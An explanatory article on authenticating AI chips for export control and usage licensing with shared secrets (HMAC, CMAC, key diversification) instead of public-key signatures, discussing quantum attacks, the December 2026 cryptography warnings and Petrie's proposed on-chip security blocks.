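# Authenticating AI chips with shared secrets and physically unclonable functions instead of public-key signatures

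## What AI chips must prove, and why public-key signatures are in doubt

AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, an American company. Chip governance refers to laws and proposals that regulate AI through this hardware, because the chips are expensive, few firms can make them, and a regulator can count them, which nobody can do with copies of a program. Most of the proposals also need a chip in a distant data center to prove something about itself, such as its identity or location, to someone who has no reason to trust the data center's owner. Some also need an authority to prove to the chip that it is allowed to run, and the chip will not run without that proof.

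Nearly every design for AI chips gets such proofs from public-key signatures, in which one party holds a secret and everyone else can check that party's proofs without it. A large quantum computer would break the signatures in common use, and in December 2026 the US government disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now deployed. In an older method, the chip and the party checking it share one secret. The chip either stores the secret as a key or derives it from tiny manufacturing differences in its silicon, using a circuit called a physically unclonable function. Shared secrets do not rely on the mathematics now in doubt, but most objections to them arise because two parties have to keep the secret instead of one.

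### What governments want from the chips

The most immediate use is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats this diversion as beyond dispute, though nobody knows its exact volume. The report prefers to locate chips with a ping-based system and follow up leads with physical inspections. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that comes back after 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometers away. But the timing doesn't show where the chip is if another device sent the reply. A smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer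 for a GPU in Shenzhen. The location check therefore depends on a proof that only that particular GPU could have made. The report expects such a system to generate leads at a feasible but non-trivial cost, and warns that the system's shortcomings have had too little attention.

Proposals for usage licensing go further. A chip would run only for a set time or amount of computation, and would then need a new license from its maker, a government or some joint body. A smuggled chip would stop working once its allowance ran out. Treaty verification is the most distant use. If rival states agreed to limit the size of training runs, for example, neither would trust the other's word, so each would want evidence from the other's chips.

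Only export control has a bill close to passage. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and in March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad, one that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and on Rehman's reading, Commerce could choose periodic on-site audits alone. The techniques must also be "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. If the bill becomes law, complying with it may therefore require no new cryptography in any chip.

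Whether the stronger options are feasible is itself a matter of dispute. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so this rests on Foster's account. (The same article lists "company attestations" among the bill's options. That appears to mean a firm's own declaration, which is a different thing from the cryptographic attestation described below.)

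On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) names the Chip Security Act as one of three bills and describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress had not yet passed the package. Faisal also reports that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to run Fleet Intelligence, its own program for monitoring processors, so that US officials can audit them. No government yet operates a system in which AI chips attest to a regulator securely enough to withstand an owner who wants to cheat and has the chip on a laboratory bench.

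### The cryptographic parts

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one letter of the message scrambles the whole output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash or to work back from a hash to an unknown message. A hash can therefore serve as a fingerprint for a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The chip can report the hash of its firmware, and an inspector can compare that with the hash of the approved version.

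For public-key signatures, the signer keeps a private key and gives out a matching public key. To sign a message, the signer hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody should be able to produce it without the private key. A message authentication code (MAC) serves a similar purpose with a single shared key. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the recipient recomputes the tag and compares the two. Anyone who can check a MAC can therefore also make one, which is not true of a signature.

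Neither tool by itself stops a cheater from recording a valid answer and replaying it later. To prevent this, the party asking the question includes a nonce, a value it never reuses, and accepts only an answer whose signature or tag covers the nonce. A chip stores its keys in fuses or protected memory. An organization usually keeps a valuable key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that computes signatures or tags on request without releasing the key.

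### Attestation and licensing

In attestation, a chip proves facts about itself, such as its identity and firmware, to a verifier. When attestation uses public-key signatures, the chip gets its own private key at the factory, and the manufacturer signs a certificate tying the matching public key to the chip's serial number. Later, the verifier sends the chip a nonce. The chip hashes its firmware, combines the hash with the nonce and any other information the verifier requested, and signs the result. The verifier checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate and the chip's signature on the report, confirms that the nonce matches the one it sent, and looks up the firmware hash in a list of approved versions.

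In licensing, an authority proves to the chip that it has granted permission to run, and this time the chip produces the nonce. The authority signs a message containing the nonce, the chip's serial number and an allowance of time or work. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer built into it. If the signature is valid, the chip runs until it has used up the allowance.

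A full scheme might need both tasks, for instance if a government wanted a chip to attest to its location before renewing the chip's license. But the two tasks require secrets to be stored in different places, and those places also depend on the choice of cryptography.

| Task | With public-key signatures | With a shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation (chip proves something to verifier) | Chip holds a secret; verifier holds only public keys | Chip and verifier both hold the secret |
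| Licensing (authority proves something to chip) | Authority holds a secret; chip holds only a public key | Authority and chip both hold the secret |

With signatures, a licensed chip stores only a public key. An owner who cuts the chip open and reads the key learns nothing that helps forge a license. The owner might still try to overwrite the key or disable the check, so the hardware must protect the key from alteration, but it doesn't need to hide it. With a shared key, the hardware must also keep the key secret, because an owner who extracts it can forge licenses for at least that chip.

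In attestation, by contrast, the chip has to guard a secret whichever kind of cryptography the designer picks, but the choice affects what the verifier holds. With shared keys, the verifier, or someone it relies on, holds a secret that it could use to fake the chip's answers. A CSET paper proposes that a certified third party run the servers of a location system, to avoid conflicts of interest. If that system used shared keys, the third party would need access to a secret for every chip it tracked.

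### How Shor's algorithm breaks RSA and elliptic curves

RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two most widely used kinds, both rely on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. An RSA public key contains a number *N*, the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. In elliptic-curve signatures, the private key is a number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *dG*, produced by adding a fixed point *G* to itself *d* times. The hard part is getting from *Q* back to *d*. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could reverse both calculations quickly by finding the period of a repeating pattern. For example, if *N* = 15, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so the period is four. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49. Of the numbers on either side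 of 49, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. With a real key the period is enormous, and no published method for ordinary computers finds it in a reasonable time. A quantum computer can work on a vast range of exponents in superposition, then apply a Fourier transform, which tends to cancel wrong periods and make the right one stand out. The number of steps grows only as roughly the cube of the key's length. For elliptic curves, the pattern is in sums of the form *xG* + *yQ*, which stay the same when *x* rises by *d* and *y* falls by 1, so finding the repeat reveals *d*.

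Hash functions and well-made MACs offer no such pattern, and the general quantum attack on them, Grover's algorithm, is far weaker.

The damage to a chip-governance scheme would depend on which private key an attacker computed. One chip's key would let them impersonate that chip, and the manufacturer's would let them certify chips that do not exist. Licensing is even more exposed. If every chip carries the same public key of the licensing authority, computing the matching private key would let the attacker write licenses for all of them without opening any. Signatures are attractive for licensing because the chip doesn't have to store a secret, but that advantage lasts only as long as nobody can compute the private key from the public one.

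### The warnings of December 2026

Until late 2026, the usual reason for replacing public-key signatures was that a large enough quantum computer could break them, though nobody had yet built one. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which oversees the security of US classified and military networks, added another reason. It wrote that AI companies had told the government about recent findings that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems" now deployed (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The agency advised the owners, operators and vendors of those networks to immediately accelerate their move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

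The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a calmer joint statement the same day. They assessed, in consultation with the companies, that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", but still asked industry to upgrade quickly.

The NSA's accompanying guidance tells operators to find and remove several methods that lack government approval, including some widely used to secure websites and sign software. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA did not describe any of these methods as broken or weakened, and that none is approved for national security systems anyway, so the list does not show which methods the AI companies broke. The agency suggested that larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, might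 serve as a stopgap where operators cannot yet upgrade.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while separately testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses are also unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards, although some early press coverage had linked the NSA's advisory to those papers. The companies named no algorithm, withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries, and gave no figure for what an attack would cost.

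Outsiders therefore have to infer which algorithm is affected. If the weaknesses are in deployed public-key cryptography and spare its post-quantum replacements, suspicion falls on RSA and elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are likely broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA and the larger curve P-384 might do for the time being. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would matter this much only alongside a big advance in quantum hardware, and nobody had mentioned one. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and told readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Prince knows more than Valsorda but was less specific, so outsiders can't identify the algorithm from either remark.

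Other reports are more cautious. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that the labs had not cracked it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. All of this would be consistent with the companies having found a mathematical shortcut but not having developed it into a working attack. The size of any such shortcut and the keys it would affect are not public.

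### The deadlines, and what they mean for a chip

The first deadline for national security systems is January 1, 2027. From that date, new acquisitions must use quantum-resistant algorithms under the NSA's current suite of approved methods (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Other federal systems have more time. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on June 22, directs the government's budget office to issue guidance with two deadlines for high-value and high-impact systems. Agencies must move key establishment, the step in which two parties agree on an encryption key, to post-quantum methods by December 31, 2030, and signatures by December 31, 2031. Attestation and licensing depend on signatures, so the 2031 deadline is the most relevant to them, though press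 reports tend to mention only 2030. The order also calls for a proposed rule that would require covered federal contractors to meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their own systems earlier, in the first half of 2027.

None of these dates applies to an AI chip simply because someone exports it. Chip designers are under pressure because some of the hardware can't be changed later. A web server can switch algorithms with a software update, but a public key in a chip's fuses or permanent boot memory stays for the life of the chip, as does any circuit built to check one kind of signature. The NSA warned buyers that neglecting quantum resistance at the time of purchase could "require costly hardware replacement". A GPU that leaves the factory in 2027 may well be running in the early 2030s. If someone can forge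 elliptic-curve signatures by then, and the chip can check no other kind, it cannot distinguish real licenses from forged ones. Designers can guard against that by building in a post-quantum signature from the start, or by replacing public keys with a secret shared between the chip and whoever needs to check it.

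## Authentication with a shared key and its resistance to quantum computers

Suppose a regulator's server, acting as the verifier, wants to know whether a particular GPU is still running approved firmware. The chip and the verifier both hold a 256-bit key *K* that nobody else has. The verifier picks a random nonce, usually of at least 128 bits, and sends it to the chip. A security processor inside the chip hashes the firmware and collects anything else the verifier has asked about, such as a usage counter. It joins the nonce, the chip's identity and this state information end to end (‖ in the formula) and computes a tag over the whole string with HMAC, a widely used MAC built from a hash function:

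tag = HMAC(*K*, nonce ‖ identity ‖ state)

The chip sends back its identity, its state and the tag, but never the key. The verifier looks up the key for that identity, recomputes the tag using its own record of the nonce, and compares the two tags. If they match, something that holds *K* computed the tag after the verifier chose the nonce. The verifier then checks the reported state as it would in a signed report.

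A valid tag, like a valid signature, doesn't prove that the reported state is true. If the owner can trick the security processor into tagging a false firmware hash, the verifier will still compute a matching tag.

A chip that checks licenses with a shared key also has the key needed to make them, and it computes tags on request when it attests. If licensing and attestation used the same key and message layout, an owner might get the chip to compute the tag for its own license. Designers prevent this by using a separate key for each job or by starting every message with a label that states its purpose. They also fix the length of each field, because otherwise chip 12 in state 3 and chip 1 in state 23 would produce the same string.

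### How HMAC and CMAC compute a tag

The obvious way to make a tag is to hash the key followed by the message. With SHA-256 this fails. SHA-256 works through its input block by block, and its output is simply its internal state after the last block. Anyone who sees the hash can carry on from there and compute the hash of a longer message without knowing the key. HMAC prevents this by hashing twice:

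HMAC(*K*, *m*) = *H*((*K*′ ⊕ opad) ‖ *H*((*K*′ ⊕ ipad) ‖ *m*))

Here *H* is the hash function, *m* is the message, and *K*′ is the key padded with zeros to the length of one hash block, which is 64 bytes for SHA-256. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The constants ipad and opad are the hexadecimal bytes 36 and 5c, each repeated to fill the block, so the inner and outer hashes in effect use different keys. An attacker sees only the outer hash, so they can't extend the inner one.

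CMAC does the same job with a block cipher, nearly always the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which encrypts 128 bits at a time under a key. It encrypts the first block of the message, combines the result with the second block by exclusive-or, encrypts again, and so on. Before the final encryption, it mixes in a second secret value, which it derives by encrypting a block of zeros. The last output is the tag. An older method, CBC-MAC, lacks the second secret value and is insecure when messages vary in length. If *T* is the CBC-MAC tag of a one-block message *m*, then *T* is also the tag of the two-block message *m* ‖ (*m* ⊕ *T*), because the two *T*s cancel and the cipher encrypts *m* a second time.

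A chip designer may well choose between HMAC and CMAC based on which circuit the chip already has. CMAC's tags can't exceed 128 bits, and its security proof no longer holds after about 2⁶⁴ blocks under one key, when internal values start to repeat. The block limit hardly matters for attestation. A chip that attests once a minute for ten years produces about five million tags, and an owner who could make it produce a billion tags a second would still need almost 600 years to reach 2⁶⁴.

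### Forgery and guessing

Cryptographers judge a MAC by a test called forgery under chosen messages. The attacker may request tags for any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier tags, and wins by producing a valid tag for any message not yet requested, even a meaningless one. A MAC is secure if no attacker with realistic resources has more than a negligible chance of winning. A chip's owner has this kind of access, since they can send the chip as many nonces as they like and record the answers.

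For the same reason, the nonce has to be unpredictable as well as new. If the verifier used consecutive numbers as nonces, an owner could collect the chip's next ten thousand answers while it was in Singapore, then ship the chip to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer behind to replay them. With random 128-bit nonces, an owner who had stored a billion answers would have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance that the verifier's next nonce was among them.

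An attacker can also guess a tag. A random guess at a *t*-bit tag succeeds with probability 1/2ᵗ, so *q* different guesses succeed with probability about *q*/2ᵗ. A million guesses at a 64-bit tag have about a 5 in 10¹⁴ chance of success. A quantum computer doesn't improve these odds, because an attacker without the key can test a guess only by submitting it to the remote verifier, which can block a chip after a few failures.

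Short tags are riskier in licensing than in attestation, because the chip checks the tag and the owner has the chip. If the chip accepted a million guesses a second and never locked, an owner could try every possible 32-bit tag in about 72 minutes. Trying every 64-bit tag would take about 585,000 years. Shortening tags to save a few bytes is therefore not worth the risk in a license, though it may be tolerable in attestation.

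### A separate key for every chip

Each chip needs its own key, because if all chips shared one, extracting it from a single chip would expose them all. In one of the two standard ways to do this, the factory generates an independent random key for each chip, writes it into the chip's fuses, and records it beside the serial number in a database. The database is small (256-bit keys for ten million chips take up 320 megabytes), but keeping it secret is hard because every organization that checks tags needs access to it or to a service that uses it.

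The other way is key diversification, which computes each chip's key from a master key *M*:

*K*ᵢ = PRF(*M*, serial numberᵢ)

A pseudorandom function (PRF) is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and HMAC can serve as one. The factory still writes *K*ᵢ into the chip, but nobody has to store a list of keys. When an answer arrives from chip *i*, the verifier's HSM recomputes *K*ᵢ from the serial number, checks the tag and discards the key.

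An attacker who extracts *K*ᵢ from one chip can impersonate that chip, but if the PRF is sound, they learn nothing useful about *M* or any other chip's key. An attacker who gets *M* can compute the key of every chip in the series, including chips that haven't been made yet. (A later section covers real thefts of this kind.) A stolen database of independent keys exposes only the chips listed at the time of the theft. Independent keys are also easier to replace individually, because the operator only has to change the chip's database entry, while a diversified scheme has to add a version number to the PRF's input.

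In practice, a design can fall between the two. A manufacturer could use a new master key for each production batch, which limits the damage from any one theft but leaves more master keys to guard. It could also give a particular verifier the key PRF(*K*ᵢ, verifier's name), which the chip can also compute. The verifier could then check that chip's answers to its own questions but couldn't fake the chip's answers to anyone else.

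The master key *M* also needs to be long. An attacker who extracts a single *K*ᵢ can test unlimited guesses at *M* against it offline, and a correct guess would expose the whole series.

### Searching for the key with Grover's algorithm

An attacker who records one exchange knows the nonce, identity, state and tag, and can try keys on their own computer until one reproduces the tag. An ordinary computer needs 2ᵏ⁻¹ tries on average for a *k*-bit key. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, needs only about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys.

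Grover's algorithm starts with a superposition that gives every possible key the same amplitude, a number whose square is the chance of seeing that key on measurement. In each step, the machine computes the tag under all the keys in superposition and flips the sign of the amplitude for the key that produces the observed tag. It then reflects every amplitude about the average. With four keys, each amplitude starts at ½. Flipping the right one to −½ lowers the average to ¼, and the reflection sends the three wrong keys to 0 and the right key to 1, so one step is enough. With more keys, each step helps less. For a k-bit key, it is best to measure after about (π/4)√(2ᵏ) steps, and each step needs the result of the one before.

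| Key length | Average tries on ordinary computers | Consecutive Grover steps, one machine | Consecutive steps with a million machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁷ | about 2⁶⁴ | about 2⁵⁴ |
| 256 bits | 2²⁵⁵ | about 2¹²⁸ | about 2¹¹⁸ |

The last column shows the limited benefit of running quantum computers in parallel. A million ordinary computers search a million times faster than one, but a million quantum computers search only a thousand times faster than one quantum computer. Each searches a millionth of the keys, and the time a quantum search takes is proportional to the square root of the number of keys.

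*Resource Constraint Estimation of In-Quantum Implementated Mini-AES* (2025) gives the usual summary that Grover's algorithm halves the security level, leaving AES-128 with 64 bits and AES-256 with 128. Many accounts stop there, but the time an attack would take also depends on how long each step takes and how many steps can run in parallel. Sixty-four bits would be alarming on ordinary hardware, since the world's Bitcoin miners together compute 2⁶⁴ hashes in less than a second. They work in parallel, though, and each hash takes little computation, whereas each Grover step runs an entire cipher as a quantum circuit. If one step took a microsecond, a single machine would need about 459,000 years to run the 2⁶⁴ × π/4 steps required for AES-128.

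More careful estimates count the gates, meaning the elementary operations, and limit how many can run one after another. NIST calls this limit MAXDEPTH. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) uses this formula for the total number of gates in a parallel search for an AES-128 key:

gates = (π/4)² × 2¹²⁸ × *g* × *d* / MAXDEPTH

Here *g* is the number of gates in one Grover step and *d* is the number of layers of gates that must run in sequence. MAXDEPTH is in the denominator because a faster attack takes more total work. To finish in half the time, an attacker needs four times as many machines, each running for half as long, which doubles the total work.

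The 2026 paper takes as its reference NIST's estimate that breaking AES-128 requires either 2¹⁷⁰/MAXDEPTH quantum gates or 2¹⁴³ ordinary ones, where MAXDEPTH is the limit on how many gates a quantum computer can run in sequence. The lowest limit NIST considered was 2⁴⁰, roughly the number it expected a quantum computer to run in a year. At that limit, the quantum attack, which uses Grover's algorithm, takes 2¹³⁰ gates, about 8,000 times fewer than the ordinary attack. But an error-corrected quantum gate is likely to require far more resources than 8,000 ordinary gates, so Grover's algorithm may offer no advantage at that limit.

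These totals depend on the circuit, and circuits keep improving. The oldest design in the 2026 comparison needs about 14.6 million gates in 194,000 layers for each step. Finishing within the 2⁴⁰ limit would take about 6 × 10²⁴ copies of it, each with nearly 3,000 error-corrected qubits. A circuit a hundred times shallower would cut the number of copies by a factor of 10,000, to 6 × 10²⁰, which is still far too many to build. Under the formula, a 256-bit key requires 2¹²⁸ times as many gates.

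The search also needs enough data to rule out wrong keys that fit by chance. *Quantum circuit for implementing AES S-box with low costs* (2025) uses two known input-output pairs for AES-128 and three for AES-256. An attacker can easily collect these from a chip that attests regularly. Including the chip's identity in the data authenticated by the tag helps a little, because the attacker then can't test one key guess against the answers of millions of chips at once.

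Nearly all of this work is on AES. Trying one key in HMAC with SHA-256 takes at least four runs of the hash's core function, so searching for an HMAC key is unlikely to take less computation. The estimates assume that the attacker starts with no knowledge of the key. The 2026 paper is about attackers who have already reduced the number of possible keys with side-channel measurements, such as readings of a device's power consumption. If those measurements left 2⁸⁰ candidates, Grover's algorithm would need only about 2⁴⁰ steps. When the attacker is the chip's owner and can measure it in a laboratory, this leakage may matter more than the nominal length of the key.

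### Attacks that need a chip to answer in superposition

Simon's algorithm, a different quantum method, weakens some MACs far more, at least in theory. It finds a hidden string *s* when a function gives the same output for *x* and *x* ⊕ *s* for every *x*. Kaplan and colleagues showed how to use it to forge tags for CBC-MAC, CMAC and GMAC, among others, in *Breaking Symmetric Cryptosystems using Quantum Period Finding* (2016).

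In CBC-MAC, let *E* be encryption under the secret key, and let *a* and *b* be two different first blocks. The tag of *a* ‖ *x* is *E*(*x* ⊕ *E*(*a*)), and the tag of *b* ‖ *x* is *E*(*x* ⊕ *E*(*b*)). If *s* = *E*(*a*) ⊕ *E*(*b*), then the messages *a* ‖ *x* and *b* ‖ (*x* ⊕ *s*) have the same tag for every *x*. An attacker who knows *s* can ask for the tag of the first message and use it to forge the second.

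An attacker without a quantum computer can find *s* only by finding two messages with the same tag, which takes around 2⁶⁴ tries with 128-bit blocks. An attacker using Simon's algorithm sends the device a superposition of all the values of *x* with both first blocks. Each query yields one random linear equation in the bits of *s*, and a little more than 128 equations are enough to solve for it. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the block length, whereas the classical proofs had established security up to about 2⁶⁴ queries.

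A similar attack breaks GMAC, which treats the message blocks as coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at a secret point *H*, and masks the result with a value that depends on a nonce. The hidden string is (*a* ⊕ *b*) multiplied by *H*, so the attacker can divide by *a* ⊕ *b* to get *H*. Using a new nonce for every message doesn't prevent the attack, because the hidden string doesn't depend on the nonce. Santoli and Schaffner (2016) independently found a forgery attack on CBC-MAC in *Using Simon's Algorithm to Attack Symmetric-Key Cryptographic Primitives*.

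Both papers assume that the attacker can send the device holding the key queries in superposition and get answers in superposition. A GPU can't do this. Its circuits read each input voltage as 0 or 1, and it returns one tag for one message. Owning a quantum computer doesn't get around this, because the attacker would need the key to run the MAC on it in superposition. But if a vendor hid the key in scrambled driver software instead of hardware, an attacker could translate the software into a quantum circuit, key included, and query that. Xavier Bonnetain and colleagues showed in 2019 that Simon's algorithm can also make some use of ordinary queries, but only against certain constructions, and the computation required still grows exponentially.

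HMAC would remain secure even if a chip could answer queries in superposition. Fang Song and Aaram Yun proved in 2017 that HMAC is a pseudorandom function against such queries, provided the hash's core function is too. For an *n*-bit output, their proof covers up to about 2ⁿᐟ⁵ or 2ⁿᐟ⁸ queries, depending on the assumptions. In 2021 Akinori Hosoyamada and Tetsu Iwata showed that, for an idealized hash function, about 2ⁿᐟ³ queries are necessary and sufficient to break HMAC's pseudorandomness. This is about 2⁸⁵ queries for a 256-bit output and 2¹²⁸ for a 384-bit one. HMAC's resistance is a minor reason to prefer it to CMAC in a new chip design, since the attacks on CMAC need hardware that no chip has.

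### What the NSA and NIST accept

Quantum computers have barely changed US guidance on symmetric keys. The NSA's *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), which sets the rules for classified and military networks, requires AES with 256-bit keys and, for general hashing, SHA-384 or SHA-512. The agency regards symmetric algorithms as secure if the key is large enough, and says those in the new suite are essentially the same as their predecessors. In slides from March, Stern (2026) showed the same choices and expected no major revisions during the transition.

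A chip designer following these rules would probably choose HMAC with SHA-384 and a 256-bit key. This is an inference, because the suite's table lists ciphers and hash functions but no MAC. HMAC with SHA-256 would fall outside the general rule on hashes. The Ascon family, which NIST selected for small devices, would also fall outside it, because the NSA considers Ascon's security level too far below that of AES-256.

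Valsorda (2026) points out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the suite aims for the 256-bit level throughout, including in its post-quantum signatures. The 256-bit key requirement therefore doesn't imply that 128-bit keys will soon be broken. NIST accepts AES-128 and uses the difficulty of finding an AES-128 key as the minimum security level for its post-quantum standards. For a chip that may stay in service for a decade, though, doubling the key length takes only another 16 bytes of fuses and removes the need to argue over whether Grover's algorithm threatens 128-bit keys.

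The NSA also accepts shared keys on their own as protection against quantum computers. Its program for guarding classified data with commercial products lets some systems use pre-shared keys, which both ends receive in advance. In a December 2024 FAQ, the agency calls this "a better near-term post-quantum solution" than public-key algorithms that nobody has validated. The endorsement concerns encrypted links, not chip attestation, and it becomes less relevant as validated public-key products arrive. The agency also warns in the FAQ that the complexity of managing keys generally restricts a related method, which mixes a shared key into a public-key exchange, to specialized applications.

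### How safe is the symmetric part?

The common claim that symmetric cryptography is safe from quantum computers is a conjecture. Nobody has proved that AES or SHA-2 (the family that includes SHA-256 and SHA-384) is hard to break, even on a classical computer. The security proofs for HMAC and CMAC assume that the hash's core function and the cipher, respectively, behave as their designers hope. That hope rests on decades of failed attempts to break AES and SHA-2.

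That record is imperfect. Researchers produced collisions for the hash function MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017, years after both had gone into wide use. These failures affected HMAC less than plain hashing, because an attacker without the key can't simply compute a collision in advance and use it to forge a tag. In 2011 cryptographers found a way to recover an AES-128 key about four times faster than by trying every key, which is still too slow to be useful in practice.

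There is still good reason to trust this conjecture more than the ones behind public-key signatures. A public key must have an exact mathematical relation to its private key, which attackers can try to exploit. Shor's algorithm uses a repeating pattern in that relation. The lattice results that Anthropic published shortly before the December warnings also exploit structure. According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, they concern lattices with extra algebraic structure and apply only at sizes far beyond those in the standards. A MAC has no public key that must preserve such a relation, so its designers are free to scramble as thoroughly as they can. But Simon's attack on CBC-MAC shows that the way a MAC uses its cipher can introduce a pattern, even when the cipher itself is sound.

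The December 2026 disclosures offer some indirect evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI found no serious weakness in SHA-2. Their joint statement doesn't mention AES, hash functions or MACs, but the post-quantum standards it describes as unaffected include SLH-DSA, a signature scheme that relies entirely on hash functions. The SHA-2 versions of SLH-DSA also use HMAC internally. The companies could hardly have called the standards unaffected if they had found a serious weakness in SHA-2. This is an inference, and it doesn't cover AES, because none of the standards depends on it.

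The best sign that AES is not the weak point is that the NSA's December advisory still refers national security systems to the suite that contains AES-256. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, agreed with Valsorda that the weak point is probably some elliptic curves. None of this rules out the later discovery of a weakness in AES. NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards but called it "prudent and urgent" for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections as AI tools improve.

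A more immediate danger is that other parts of the system still use public-key cryptography. If the chip accepts firmware updates signed with an elliptic-curve key, someone who can forge that signature can install firmware that makes the security processor produce valid tags for false data. The shared keys can also be exposed on their way from the factory to the verifier. The NSA warned in December, as Matishak and Martin reported, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. This matters little for signatures, because a signature forged in 2035 can't affect a check made in 2027. But if a factory sends a file of shared keys over a link protected by RSA or elliptic curves, an eavesdropper can store the traffic, decrypt it years later, and impersonate every chip in the file that is still running.

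## Shared-secret designs proposed for AI chips

Nearly all published designs for licensing AI chips use public-key signatures, and the main exception uses shared keys only as a backup. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block performs a simple but essential operation, such as routing a data packet, only while it has a current license.

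Each block keeps its own usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises by a set amount when the block accepts a license, and falls by one with each operation. If the allowance is zero, the operation stops. Each block generates its own nonce for every license, and the owner passes messages between the block and the authority. The blocks stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip with no internet connection.

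To run the chip without licenses, an owner has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary logic beside them. In Petrie's main design, each block checks an elliptic-curve signature with a hardwired public key. The check takes about 9,000 gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100.

Thousands of blocks make physical attacks harder but don't help if someone computes the authority's private key. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block in each chip, so that no single flaw unlocks the whole chip. Some blocks should resist attacks by quantum computers, and ideally some should use no cryptography. Another variant avoids random numbers, because it is hard to verify that a random-number generator is sound.

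Mixing signature blocks with shared-key blocks works because the chip needs every kind of block. If a tenth of the blocks used shared keys, that tenth would stay halted even if an attacker broke elliptic curves. A thief who stole the authority's shared keys would still have to get past the signature blocks. But each added kind of block is one more thing that can fail, and losing the key database would stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

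### The AES block and its size

Petrie describes the shared-key block in two short paragraphs. Each block stores a 256-bit key in antifuses, memory cells that a high voltage changes permanently, and the authority keeps a copy. The block generates a random nonce, and the authority uses AES-256 to produce what Petrie calls a signature, though it is a MAC.

The paper gives no message format. In the simplest version, the authority would encrypt the 128-bit nonce, and the block would do the same and compare the results. The nonce would then fill AES's input, leaving no room for an amount, so every license would have to grant the same fixed allowance. To include an amount, a designer could shorten the nonce or use CMAC, which handles longer messages.

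Separate keys also make it less likely that an old license will work again. The signature blocks share a public key, so a license for one block would work in any other that generated the same nonce. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, would accumulate about 36 trillion licenses. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one of the old ones at about 10⁻²⁵. With separate keys, only the block's own 3,650 or so old licenses matter, and the chance falls to about 10⁻³⁵.

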